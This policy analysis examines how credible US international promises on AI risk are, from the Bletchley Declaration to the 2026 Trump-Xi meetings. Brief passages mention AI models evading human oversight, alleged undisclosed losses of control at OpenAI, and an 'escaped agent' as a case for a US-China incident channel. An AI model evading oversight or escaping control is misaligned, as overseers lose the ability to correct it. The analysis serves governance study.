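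A change of party looks like a bigger danger to US promises. The presidency changed hands six times between 1993 and 2025, and each time it also changed party. Suppose a pledge has a 0.9 probability of surviving a handover within one party and a 0.1 probability of surviving a change of party. If the two kinds of handover were equally common, the average would be 0.5, as in the earlier example. But the probability of the pledge surviving two changes of party would be only 0.01 (0.1 × 0.1).

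Audience costs do little to stop a new leader from abandoning a predecessor's promise. They fall on leaders who break their own word, and a successor who campaigned against the promise may gain votes by ending it. Schmidt quotes a statement by Australia's prime minister, who expressed regret after the US left the Iran deal but added that Trump had long promised to leave.

Other governments might blame the president and resume normal cooperation with the next one. Putnam left open how far a leader's reputation carries over to the country. Schmidt's data suggest that some of the damage lasts, since treaty members were still cooperating less with a country ten years after it left, which is longer than a US president can normally serve. Schmidt did not test whether a new leader speeds up the recovery.

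Federalism can soften the effect of a change of party in the presidency. A Republican president who drops an AI pledge is unlikely to persuade the three Democratic-led states with frontier laws to repeal them, although White House pressure seems to have worked in Republican-led Utah. State laws are therefore a better backup for a federal pledge when the president's opponents, rather than allies, govern the states that have them.

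### Promises that nobody can check

A promise may also lack credibility because nobody can see whether the government is keeping it. Schelling's example was buying a vote in a secret election. The buyer cannot see how the person voted, so the bargain may have to depend on something visible, such as who wins.

A risk ceiling has this problem in an extreme form. Suppose the United States promises to keep the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe below one in 100,000, but the true figure is one in 1,000. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 99 percent, compared with at least 99.99 percent if the promise were kept. A foreign government that saw no catastrophe for a decade would have learned almost nothing about whether the United States had kept its promise. The same would be true of a promise from China or Britain.

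An agreement would have to be based on facts outsiders can observe, such as whether a developer ran a certain test, what it found, and whether the developer then released the model. Secrecy makes even this difficult, as when the NSA withholds its threshold for reviewing models. Schelling suggested beginning with small bargains, so that each side can test the other's good faith with little at stake. Two governments could start by exchanging test results on one kind of danger before either accepts a limit.

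Divided authority may make a country's promises more believable. Cowhey noted that a country's domestic politics affect how well others can monitor it. When a government has independent rivals, more people have a reason to publish its failures. For example, California's complaint against OpenAI alleged far more losses of control than the company had publicly disclosed. Any foreign government could read the complaint without needing inspectors or an intelligence service.

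## What the United States has promised other countries about AI risk

The United States has never promised another country that it would set a limit on the catastrophic risk that frontier models may create. Since 2023 its officials have joined statements that describe this risk, agreed to share tests with allies, and accepted that humans should control certain weapons. They have signed one binding treaty on AI, but no president has sent it to the Senate.

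| Statement | Who acted for the US | Form | Content on acceptable risk | US law behind it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Biden administration | Political commitment | Warns of catastrophic harm; no limit | Biden's reporting duty, though the declaration did not require it | Trump revoked the duty in January 2025 |
| Testing agreement with Britain, April 2024 | Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo | Political commitment | None | None | Testing continues |
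| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Biden administration | Political commitment | Governments to help work out thresholds for severe risk | None at federal level | No agreed thresholds |
| Council of Europe AI convention, September 2024 | Biden administration | Treaty, signed but not ratified | Protects human rights; no limit on catastrophic risk | None | Never sent to the Senate |
| Nuclear statement with China, November 2024 | President Biden | Matching summaries of a meeting | Humans decide on nuclear use | The president's command of the forces | No known reversal |
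| Paris summit, February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance | Refusal to sign | None | None needed | – |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | White House adviser Michael Kratsios | Political commitment | None | None | No limit to keep or break |
| Dialogue and incident channel with China, September 2026 | President Trump | Separate written summaries | None | None | No published rules for the channel |
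| Shenzhen meeting with China, November 2026 | Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Spoken remarks | Humans involved in military decisions; undefined "guardrails" | The president's command of the forces | Too early to tell |

### From Bletchley to Seoul

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the danger together, but each country would choose its own policies. Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed his order on AI, which imposed a reporting duty on developers. The declaration did not mention that duty, and President Trump could revoke the order in 2025 without breaking any commitment the United States had made at Bletchley.

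That same week, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a code of conduct for AI developers. The accompanying principles describe systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights as "not acceptable". They do not specify how large a risk must be to count as substantial.

Governments came closest to discussing a risk ceiling in Seoul in May 2024. The United States, 26 other countries and the EU endorsed a ministerial statement on thresholds at which a frontier model's risk would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations". China attended the summit but did not endorse the statement. The ministers' examples of severe risk included a model that helps terrorists make chemical or biological weapons and one that evades human oversight. They wanted proposals for thresholds in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but governments had not agreed on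 any by then.

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, made a more specific promise in Seoul. Each promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The three frontier laws have since made part of this binding by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The states have therefore done more than any federal body to carry out the Seoul commitments, without a federal request to do so.

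### Human control of nuclear weapons

President Biden and President Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to both governments' summaries of the meeting, the leaders affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. There was no signed text, and the summaries included no method for either side to check the other.

The United States could still make this promise with unusual confidence because it already followed the rule. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. A month after the Lima meeting, Congress put a similar principle into the annual defence act as a statement of policy. The president commands the nuclear forces, so keeping the promise did not require a new agency or cooperation from any company or state.

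It is less clear how firmly US officials wanted to commit themselves. The first version of a US-led declaration on military AI, published in February 2023, contained a similar sentence about nuclear weapons, but the final version that November did not.

The Lima statement also covered a much narrower danger than a frontier AI law does. A country could comply with it fully while one of its developers released a model that helped someone build a biological weapon.

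### Paris, New Delhi and the United Nations

In Paris in February 2025, about 60 governments signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China, India and the EU signed, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain objected instead that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The US refusal showed that the new administration would not continue the work begun in Seoul, but it did not remove any limit, because the statement contained no risk thresholds.

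A year later the administration seemed more selective, accepting a promise to cooperate that restricted no one but rejecting an international body with a say over American companies. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the United States and more than 80 other governments endorsed a voluntary declaration that mentioned secure and trustworthy AI but set no limit on risk. Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

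US policy at the United Nations changed more sharply. In March 2024 the United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which members adopted without a vote. It called on countries not to use AI systems that pose "undue risks" to human rights, but did not cover military uses. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the panel's 40 members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The US delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

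President Trump made his one offer to the UN on AI in September 2025, when he told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The system would catch countries that violate an existing treaty, but it would not limit what AI developers may do.

### The treaty that never reached the Senate

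The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law on 5 September 2024. The convention binds countries that ratify it. Each party must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and consider whether to ban certain uses, but parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security. The convention could support a ban on a particular abusive use of AI, but it sets no limit on the chance of a catastrophe.

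One of the convention's final clauses lets a federal country, such as the United States, limit its obligations to what its own division of powers allows, as long as the convention applies to the central government. Where a subject belongs to the states, the central government must inform them of the provisions and encourage them to act. This resembles the promise in the Iran nuclear deal to "actively encourage" state officials. The negotiators evidently expected that some national governments would be unable to make commitments on behalf of their states, and wrote the exception into the treaty instead of excluding them.

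### Agreements with allied testing institutes

Cooperation between testing institutes has lasted better than cooperation between leaders. In April 2024 the United States and Britain agreed to develop shared tests for advanced models and to exchange staff and information. Later that year their testing institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In November 2024 the United States convened a network of institutes from ten governments, counting the EU as one.

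In 2025 the US institute replaced "safety" in its name with "standards" and the British institute replaced it with "security", but the testing continued. In September 2025 the two countries signed a non-binding technology deal that provided for their institutes to work together, and Britain's institute helped test the safeguards on Fable 5 in 2026.

Access for this work depends on the goodwill of officials who have other priorities. The United States suspended the technology deal in December 2025 during trade disputes that included food standards and Britain's digital services tax. In June 2026, the Fable 5 export controls did not exempt British testers. Neither decision was about the quality of the tests. None of these agreements obliges the United States to act on a bad test result.

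### The Washington summit of September 2026

The United States and China held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round before President Biden left office. The Trump administration resumed talks in 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a dialogue that took place while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), Bessent focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents when he met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit.

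On 24 September, the main day of talks, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position, in a post quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). China's summary of the talks suggests a more active position. According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

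The next day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, however, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), that records a dialogue and an incident channel. China's own list of eight results, published on 26 September, also records both.

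The US and Chinese texts differ slightly. The fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says the countries "established" a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange "by November 2026". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts it "in" November. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's list, published within a day, uses "AI" throughout. The difference has no practical effect, but it shows that the two governments could not be relied on to describe even a small agreement the same way.

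An exchange of views does not limit risk, but an incident channel might reduce it if one government warned the other about an escaped agent or a cyberattack that looked deliberate but was not. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. A 1971 agreement between the two governments might be a closer model because it specified what they would report. Each agreed to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation.

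The US government must also learn of an incident before it can warn China. No federal statute requires frontier developers to report incidents, and the reports required by state frontier laws go to state offices. If Congress preempted these state duties before creating federal ones, American officials would have less information to share with China through the channel their president had set up. The FRONTIER Act would help by directing the reports to a federal office.

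### Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Pacific economies. They and their officials have since given three accounts of what the two leaders agreed about AI.

Trump said that he and Xi had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the two discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. The same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A president can consistently seek an agreement with one rival while opposing worldwide rules. But without details of the guardrails, nobody can tell whether either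 country has violated them.

Treasury Secretary Bessent was more specific in a television interview on 20 November, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Later in the interview, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

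A rule against letting AI make any military decision is broader than a rule against letting AI launch major operations. Suppose a commander orders a small raid and lets an AI system choose the targets without further approval. That would break the broader rule, since the system decides whom to attack, but not the narrower one, since the raid is small and a human launched it. Armies are more likely to want AI autonomy in fast, local fighting than in the decision to start a war, so a country that accepted only the narrower rule would give up much less.

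China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". His proposal covers all AI, not only military systems, so it is broader than anything Bessent described. The summary attributes the proposal only to Xi, but reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so it does distinguish joint decisions from one leader's opinion. It mentions neither guardrails nor an agreement on military AI, and the remarks it attributes to Trump do not mention AI.

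The accounts do not contradict one another. Xi may have agreed in conversation to what Bessent described, and Chinese officials may have preferred a general phrase that did not restrict their armed forces. Bessent may also have described a friendly exchange as an agreement. The published evidence does not show which happened.

### What exists in writing

Each government issued a written summary for September, and the two have nearly the same content on the dialogue and the channel. For Shenzhen, there is China's summary of Xi's remarks. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. Udinmwen adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

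The Lima statement of 2024 and the Shenzhen agreement were both unsigned, but the Lima statement was better documented because both governments wrote down the same sentence about nuclear weapons within a day. In Shenzhen, an official from one side, who does not command troops, made the most specific promise in an interview.

US practice gives some support to Bessent's version. A Pentagon directive issued in 2023 requires weapons to allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". During its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, partly over the company's refusal to let its models run fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. But the military decides what counts as "appropriate", and the defense secretary can rewrite the directive. In February 2026, both the United States and China declined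 to endorse a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain.

No state law could interfere with this promise, because states do not direct the armed forces in war and the frontier laws exclude lawful federal activity from their definition of catastrophic risk. The president could carry it out immediately by ordering the Pentagon to comply, and a successor could cancel the order just as quickly. China could not easily verify the order or its cancellation, because a weapon under human control may look the same from outside as one that is not.

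Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December in Miami, at a summit of the G20 group of large economies. If they issued a joint statement there about which military decisions require a human, other governments could cite it when urging both leaders to keep to it.

### How China, the EU and Britain describe US reliability

Foreign officials seldom say publicly that an ally or negotiating partner is unreliable. When they have expressed doubts, they have mostly pointed to the federal government's actions.

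Chinese complaints concern technology controls. At the Geneva dialogue in 2024, China's delegation protested against US restrictions on its AI industry. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said before the Paris summit that worsening relations between the two countries were damaging their cooperation on AI risk. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the key to progress was "taking concrete action to implement the consensus" the two leaders had already reached. Xi was speaking about the whole relationship, but the remark fits the AI talks, since the United States had tightened its chip controls three days earlier. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military agreement. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) were less confident about the wider truce, citing the chip controls, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington.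 After the September summit, analysts had likewise told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that AI was a shared risk but that competition loomed.

The clearest European complaint was about trade. In January 2026 Trump threatened European countries with new tariffs in a dispute over Greenland, despite a trade agreement the EU and the United States had made the previous summer. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, answered that "a deal is a deal" and that a handshake between friends "must mean something". An official who distrusts an American promise on tariffs has some reason to distrust one on AI, but von der Leyen did not draw that conclusion.

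British ministers have been more careful in public. After Washington suspended the technology deal in December 2025, the prime minister's office said that the relationship remained strong and that it still wanted the deal to succeed. Britain's institute needs access to American models for its tests, so the government has a reason to keep any doubts private.

None of these officials mentioned the dispute between Washington and the states, though a handful of public remarks is weak evidence of what their governments think. Foreign observers do know about the dispute. China's state news agency reported California's suit against OpenAI in some detail, and the Council of Europe's negotiators provided for federal countries in their treaty. But the officials' complaints are about chip controls, tariffs and suspended deals, all actions a president can take without the states' consent.

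Foreign governments may also have had no reason to complain about the states, because the United States has not yet promised anything on AI that California or Texas could obstruct. If it agreed to a limit on AI risk that depended on access to company records or on state audits, its partners might care much more about who could enforce it.

### Closer ties with Europe after the election

Smith, Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick argue that the November election could bring the United States closer to Europe on AI. A Democratic Congress is more likely to want binding safety rules, and Europe already has some. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act's threshold for these models is 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the figure in the American frontier laws. Under a voluntary code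 that accompanies the Act, each developer decides in advance which risks it will accept, much as it does under the state laws.

A federal law with similar duties would make cooperation easier. The European Commission's AI Office would have an American counterpart with legal powers, and a developer might be able to satisfy both with the same tests. The two governments could also compare their thresholds for acceptable risk, which they cannot do while the American one is secret or left to companies.

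The argument is stronger for American law than for diplomacy. The president will still conduct foreign policy until January 2029, and he has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. Congress could fund CAISI's work with European testers and, if it can pass a law, require the agency to share its methods, but it could not make the president sign an agreement with the European Union.
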